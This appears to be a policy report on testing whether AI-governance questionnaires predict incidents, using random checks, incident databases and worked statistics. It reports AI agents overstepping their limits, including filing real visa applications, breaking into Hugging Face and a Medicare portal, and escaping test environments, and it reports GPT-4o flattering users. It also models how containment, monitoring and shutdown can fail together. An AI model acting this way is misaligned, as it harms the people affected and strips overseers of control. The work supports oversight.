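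Back-checks also require a measurement that can be repeated. A second team could rerun a sample of an auditor's tests on the same version of a model within days, but it would have more trouble repeating an auditor's judgement that a company has a sound safety culture.

### Remedies and what they cost

Supervisors have several ways to make answers more truthful, and each works best against a different problem.

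| Remedy | Most useful against | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for evidence | Optimism and literal answers | Staff time at the firm and the supervisor | Plausible, mostly opinion |
| Random checks | Deceit and careless reporting | Skilled checkers and access to the firm | Good, but only as part of a package in Gujarat |
| Rotating questions | Copied and rehearsed answers | Harder comparison between years | None in these cases |
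| Whistleblower channels | Deceit and old answers left in place | A share of any recovery, and long delays | One clear case |

Asking for evidence is the easiest change to an existing form. For an AI agent, Imsirovic suggested asking for logs that let the company reconstruct what the agent did, and proof that someone had tested its permissions. Such records are harder to improvise than a paragraph about human oversight. But they take time to review, some contain trade secrets or customers' data, and a dishonest firm can fabricate them, as DeepDelver alleges Delve did.

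Rotating the questions each year would make it harder for firms to reuse old answers or buy a template, but the supervisor could compare answers across years only for the questions it kept. Nobody in the seven cases tried this and measured the result.

Whistleblowers cost the government little until a case succeeds. They then receive between 15% and 30% of the recovery, according to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative, the firm that represented MORSECORP's head of security. That client received $851,000, or about 18.5%. The government kept more than $3.7 million and learned of a false score that its own assessors had not caught. But the case took 26 months from complaint to settlement. Whistleblowing also relies on an employee who knows that an answer is false and is willing to risk a career to report it. California law protects some AI safety staff from retaliation but doesn't offer them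 a share of the fine.

Random checks don't depend on an insider, and a supervisor can combine them with requests for evidence. Suppose a firm answers 50 questions and only afterwards learns which ten randomly selected answers it must prove. If one of its answers is false, the chance that it must defend that answer is 20%, just below the 22% in the MORSECORP example. If five are false, the chance that at least one is selected is 69%. The firm has to assemble evidence for only ten answers, though it must be ready to support any of them.

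Checking only ten of each firm's 50 answers also saves the supervisor work. If each answer takes an examiner a day to check, ten answers from each of 100 firms would take 1,000 days, or about five examiners working for a year. Checking all 50 would take about 25 examiners.

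## How an AI questionnaire could be tested against incidents

A random check can show that an insurer's answer was false, but finding out whether insurers with good answers go on to harm fewer customers requires a separate test. If every insurer reported twice its real average time for reviewing a refused claim, all the answers would be false, but the insurers with the hastiest reviews would still rank lowest.

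### Checking whether the answers are true

Examiners should visit a random sample of the firms that answered, including some whose answers looked excellent. If a state with 200 insurers flags the 40 with the worst answers and examiners visit only those, they will miss any unflagged insurer that described a control well but doesn't have it. They could instead visit 20 flagged and 20 unflagged insurers, chosen at random. Each flagged insurer in the sample would then represent two in the state, and each unflagged one would represent eight. If two of the flagged insurers and five of the unflagged ones had answered falsely about human review, the estimated total for the state would be 2 × 2 + 5 × 8 = 44 insurers, or 22%.

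Examiners should rate each control before they read the firm's description of it, since the description could sway them. A second examiner should separately rate the controls in some of the files. If the two examiners disagree, a difference between their ratings and the firm's answer is weak evidence that the firm is wrong.

The percentage of files on which examiners agree makes them look more consistent than they are. Suppose two examiners rate the same 100 files, each passes 90, and they agree on 86. If they had each passed 90% of files at random, they would have agreed on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, counts only agreement beyond chance. Here it is (86 − 82) / (100 − 82) = 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

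The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of this kind. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research rated ten AI incidents using the same news reports and instructions. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for close ratings, was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under EU law. The sample is very small, and news reports contain less information than an examination file. But the result suggests that supervisors should measure how well examiners agree before using their ratings to grade firms.

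Examiners can check some answers against the firm's own logs. An insurer's claims software typically records when a reviewer opened a file and what they decided. After the insurer has answered, an examiner can pick a week of refusals and count how many files a reviewer opened for more than a minute. The examiner should also put a test claim through the system and look for it in the log, because logs can fail, as Anthropic's log of its contractors' chats did.

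Comparing answers from two years can sometimes expose an error. California's state agencies report each year on their use of high-risk automated decision systems. According to *California admits using high-risk AI* (Johnson, 2026), they reported none in 2025 and six in 2026, including systems they had failed to report the year before. The comparison takes almost no effort, but it catches only the mistakes that respondents later correct.

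### Setting up a test of prediction

The supervisor first has to define an incident, and existing definitions differ. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing couldn't load a practice copy of a government form, found the real one on a State Department website, and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there. The department processed none of them, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers build mostly from news reports, accepts events that nearly caused harm, so the applications could qualify. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* separates incidents, which caused harm, from hazards, which plausibly could have.

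Legal definitions of an incident are no clearer. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) treats OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face as reportable under EU law, while *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes this as unclear.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, offer a template that requires the analyst to state such choices: who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harm to count, and over what period. For home insurers, the question might be "In a year, how many legitimate home claims sorted by an AI model does the insurer refuse or delay by more than 30 days?" The imaginary insurer's 1,200 hailstorm customers would count under this definition.

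Next, the supervisor writes down which answers will flag a firm, before anyone knows which firms had incidents. Otherwise, the supervisor may be tempted to search the form afterwards for questions that happen to fit. On a form with 50 questions unrelated to incidents, two or three would appear to predict them by chance at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

Incidents can be hard to link to the firms that answered the questionnaire. If a vendor's chatbot misinforms the customers of three insurers, a newspaper may name only the vendor, which never filled in the form. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, faced this problem when they compared AI incidents with companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Instead of relying on the incident databases' labels, they used an AI model to read each record and identify both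 the company that provided the system and the one that deployed it, including brands and subsidiaries owned at the time. In one case, the AI Incident Database had listed hackers who exploited a Meta system as its deployers, alongside Meta.

The supervisor must also allow for how much each firm uses AI. An insurer that sorts 5,000 claims a year and wrongly delays 50 has an error rate of 1%, five times that of an insurer that sorts 400,000 and wrongly delays 800. The larger insurer will still attract more attention because it delays more claims. The state regulators collect the number of AI systems on their form, so they would also need to ask how many decisions each system makes.

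### An example with 200 insurers

With these choices made, the comparison is simple. In this invented example, 200 insurers fill in the form, the regulator flags 40 of them, and ten insurers have an incident in the following year.

| | Had an incident | Had no incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 156 | 160 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The form flagged six of the ten insurers that had an incident, so its sensitivity is 60%. It left 156 of the other 190 unflagged, so its specificity is about 82%. Of the flagged insurers, 15% had an incident, compared with 5% of all insurers and 2.5% of the unflagged ones.

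A regulator with time for 40 inspections would do well to start with the 40 flagged insurers, six of which had incidents. If it picked 40 insurers at random, it would find on average two of the ten that had incidents, and it would find six or more only about once in 200 attempts. But a flag is a poor basis for punishing an insurer, since the other 34 flagged insurers had no incident.

Ten incidents are too few to measure sensitivity precisely. With a 60% result, the 95% interval, the range of true values that fit the result reasonably well, is roughly 31% to 83%. The form might therefore miss about two-thirds of the insurers that matter or only one in six. With 100 incidents and the same result, the interval would narrow to about 50% to 69%. Collecting 100 incidents at ten a year would take a decade, and the form would have to stay the same throughout, but the insurance regulators' form went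 through several versions in its first year.

The questionnaire should also outperform a simpler method. If the regulator could identify six of the ten just by choosing the 40 largest insurers, it wouldn't need the questionnaire for this purpose. Size was a strong predictor in the studies of cyber insurance claims.

A questionnaire that predicts incidents may not keep doing so. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which companies that disclosed cybersecurity risks were more likely to be breached later. The link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began disclosing the risk whether or not they were especially exposed to it. A supervisor would therefore have to repeat the test every few years.

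### The records available in late 2026

No current source of incidents is good enough for this test. The table compares five of them.

| Source | What it covers | Duplicates | Whether one can identify the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Mostly news reports in English; 1,618 entries by the end of July 2026 | Editors group reports, but one entry can cover thousands of cases | Usually |
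| OECD monitor | News reports; about 17,600 incidents and hazards by September 2026 | Likely when coverage lasts more than four days | Usually only by reading the articles |
| Legally required reports | Serious events that fit narrow definitions; mostly confidential | Few, though several authorities may receive the same report | Yes, if one has access |
| Complaints to insurance regulators | Customers who notice a problem and complain | Several customers may report one fault | The insurer, yes; whether AI was involved, often not |
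| Insurance claims | Insured losses; private | Few | Yes, for the insurer or broker that holds them |

The AI Incident Database is the easiest to use but the least suited to estimating rates. Its editor, Atherton (2026), warns in *AI Incident Roundup* that clusters of entries partly reflect what somebody chose to research. For example, one batch of 148 entries contains many from Kosovo because Atherton worked backwards through local election coverage. The same batch has 27 entries on scams and impersonation but only five on economic harms such as pricing and the scoring of job applicants, the category closest to what an insurer's models do. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of all submissions.

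One entry can also represent far more harm than another. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, covering two cases, and 12 for 2025, covering between 10,000 and 110,000 cases. Most of the 2025 cases came from summaries that the database treats as single incidents, such as a statement by OpenAI about its users.

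The OECD's monitor has more entries because software gathers them from a news service and language models classify them. The OECD doesn't verify the news reports, and it warns that its software is likely to treat an article published more than four days after an event as a separate event. The monitor held 9,218 incidents in spring 2026, not counting hazards. Allmendinger and colleagues kept 6,129 from a later copy, after removing reports that didn't involve harm and merging those that matched each other or entries in the two other databases they used. An analyst who just counted entries could easily be off by a third.

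The firm responsible for an incident is usually identifiable in the AI Incident Database. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that only 4% of incidents had an unknown deployer. But most named deployers are technology and car companies, and 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents in Allmendinger and colleagues' study involved no company registered with the SEC. A state regulator might therefore find hardly any of the insurers it supervises in either database.

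Required reports name the firm and should contain far more detail than newspaper coverage, but so far there are very few. According to Fischer and Presta, no case of an AI agent breaking out has clearly met the definition in California, New York or Illinois. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, reports in its brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that California officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU of that incident. However, a European Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

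Insurance regulators' best source of incident data is probably the complaints they already receive, which name the insurer and cover ordinary customers. Customers may not know that an AI model refused their claim, so an examiner would have to trace a sample of complaints back to the system that made each decision.

All five sources miss harm that builds up slowly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a distinct event to report. If an insurer's model overcharged 50,000 customers by $3 a month, the overcharging could go unrecorded for the same reason.

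### How reporting can reverse the result

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages an incident must pass to enter a public database: someone must detect it, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it, and the database must then pick up the report and accept it. If 70% of the incidents that reached each stage passed it, about 12% would enter the database (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12).

This would do less damage if every firm lost the same share. But a well-run firm probably detects more of its own failures and is more willing to report them. Here is what could happen to firms with weak and strong controls:

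| | Weak firms | Strong firms |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that have an incident | 10% | 5% |
| Incidents that become known | 30% | 80% |
| Firms with an incident on record | 3% | 4% |

The weak firms have twice the incident rate, but the strong firms look worse because they report a larger share of their incidents. A supervisor who tested a questionnaire against this record would conclude that good answers predict incidents, and might drop the most useful questions. Testing 10,000 firms would only make the supervisor more confident in the same wrong conclusion. At these incident rates, strong firms look worse whenever they report more than twice as large a share of their incidents as weak firms do.

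The numbers are invented, but AI developers have shown how much detection matters. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face became known, other developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. A count taken in June would have made those developers look safer than they were. Reporting can also lag. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox.

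If supervisors look harder for incidents at firms the questionnaire flagged, they will find more of them there, and the questionnaire will seem to predict incidents better than it does. They can avoid this by searching just as hard at a random sample of unflagged firms.

Epidemiologists estimate how many cases they are missing by comparing two separate lists. Suppose a regulator finds 40 incidents through complaints and 30 through a check of insurers' logs, and 12 are on both lists. The complaints included 12 of the 30 incidents in the logs, or 40%. If they included 40% of all incidents, there were about 100 in total. The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Two databases built from the same newspapers would violate this assumption, and the estimated total would be too low. A regulator could do the calculation separately for weak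 and strong firms and correct each group's incident rate.

### Ways to rely less on incident reports

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. If there were ten near misses for every incident, the regulator in the example above could have about 100 events after one year. However, firms have even more freedom over whether to notice a near miss than an injury. Near misses would be most useful where a machine records them, as when an agent tries to reach a forbidden website.

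Outside tests of deployed systems don't rely on firms' reports. A regulator could submit the same 500 invented claims, with known correct outcomes, to every insurer's claims model. If one insurer's model wrongly refused ten and another's wrongly refused 30, the gap would be too large to attribute to chance. The regulator would also get a result for all 200 insurers, instead of learning mainly from the ten that had an incident. That makes outside testing the best of these designs for ordinary errors. It can't cover harms that are unsafe to provoke, and the regulator would need to keep insurers from recognising the invented claims.

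Introducing the questionnaire in stages would instead test whether asking the questions changes what firms do. State regulators could randomly assign states to start in 2027, 2028 or 2029. If insurers in the first group improved more than those still waiting, the questionnaire probably helped. The 12 states in the insurance pilot volunteered, so comparing them with other states would be less convincing. Many large insurers use the same model in every state, so a fix prompted by the questionnaire in Iowa would also benefit customers in states that hadn't started. Researchers could therefore concentrate on insurers that operate in only one state. They would also need an outcome such as the invented claims, rather than reported incidents, because a questionnaire that made insurers more alert could lead them to report more incidents.

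A supervisor can also start from each incident and look up what the firm had answered. This needs no new powers if the supervisor already has the answers, and it can begin with a single case. However, reviewers who know that something went wrong can find an ominous phrase in almost any answer. One remedy is to mix the answers of ten insurers that had incidents with those of 40 similar insurers that didn't, remove the names, and ask reviewers to pick out the ten. The other 40 are needed to learn about false alarms.

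### Looking back at real incidents

Allmendinger and colleagues made the largest comparison of this kind, using SEC filings from before and after 1,901 incidents. As with questionnaires, companies describe their own risks in these filings and can be liable for false statements. The researchers sorted the incidents and disclosed risks into 24 types, then checked whether each company had disclosed the relevant type before the incident.

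Companies had disclosed the type of risk before the incident in 45% of cases, and in half of all cases they didn't disclose it before or after. The filings eventually covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Companies have to tell investors about risks to their business, and harm to the public often costs them nothing.

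The 45% figure exaggerates how much companies foresaw, because a company that lists many risks will match many incidents by chance. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year. The filings matched 62% of actual system failures in advance, only slightly more than the 54% they matched after shuffling. The study also includes only companies that had incidents, so it can't show how often a company disclosed a risk and then had no incident.

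Two OpenAI incidents can be examined more closely because the company had answered the OECD's questionnaire before both, on 15 April 2025. Ten days later, it finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

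OpenAI had described its outside testers in its Hiroshima report and explained that test results inform release decisions. Nothing in these answers appears to have been false.

But the answers did not show that OpenAI's release process had no test for this behaviour, a gap that mattered ten days later. The update did well on the standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI says it used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, and less to block a release.

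A better question would have been "Which behaviours can stop an update, and which do you only track?" A supervisor could have asked this without guessing that flattery would be the problem, and a truthful list would have shown the gap. Version 2.0 of the OECD's form includes a question about release decisions, which comes closer.

The break-in at Hugging Face came 15 months after the same set of answers. This time the OECD had asked about something very close to the cause, namely when and how developers test models in secure environments. OpenAI answered that "testing occurs in environments which meet high security standards", with logs, monitoring and access only for authorised users. These measures mainly prevent unauthorised access and information leaks, but the danger in July 2026 was that agents would escape the test environment.

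The 2025 answer may have been accurate when OpenAI wrote it. OpenAI has filed again since, so a full review would compare both reports with the environment it used in July. A supervisor could have learned more by asking, "When did you last try to get a model out of its test environment, and did it succeed?" A developer would have to give a date and a result, or admit that it had never tried.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission was assessing the two companies' replies in early December 2026 and could open formal investigations that month. Investigations could provide more evidence, because officials could compare what each company wrote before the incidents with its internal records.

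Two cases from one company can't establish how often the OECD's questionnaire fails. They are also unusual because OpenAI published detailed accounts of both. A less open company's failures would be harder to trace, so reviews of this kind may reveal most about developers that publish such accounts.

### Catastrophes too rare to count

None of these designs can validate a questionnaire directly against catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills thousands of people. If each of ten frontier developers had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, about one would occur per century. Collecting ten events, as in the insurance example, would take around 1,000 years. Even if one occurred and the questionnaire had flagged the responsible developer, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would still run from about 21% to 100%.

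A record without catastrophes is weak evidence too. Five years without one at ten developers gives 50 developer-years, which is still compatible, at the 95% level, with a yearly risk as high as about 6% at each developer. If the risks were independent, the chance of a catastrophe at one or more of the ten would then be about 45% every year. The developers will also have replaced their models several times by the end of the five years, so a supervisor may learn little about the current models from the early years.

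Supervisors can still test some of the steps that could lead to a catastrophe. For example, a developer's agents might try to leave their test environment ten times a year. If the barrier fails one time in ten, monitoring misses one escape in ten, and staff fail to shut down one undetected agent in 100 before it does serious damage, the expected rate is 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 catastrophes a year, or one per 1,000 years. The first three figures come from events common enough to count or to provoke safely in a drill, so a supervisor could check whether developers with better questionnaire answers have fewer escapes.

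Multiplying the figures is risky because it assumes that the safeguards fail independently. At Anthropic, one setting disabled both the filter and the log. If monitoring in the example always failed along with the barrier, the disaster would be ten times more likely than calculated. Examiners should look for anything that could disable several safeguards at once, such as a shared password or a single administrator.

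Estimates of the last step, from an undetected escape to mass harm, still rest mostly on expert opinion. Mengesha and colleagues suggest giving no estimate when experts can't agree, or when their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. For many catastrophic risks, giving no estimate is probably the honest choice. But a supervisor can still check whether a developer's answers are true, for example with a timed shutdown drill.
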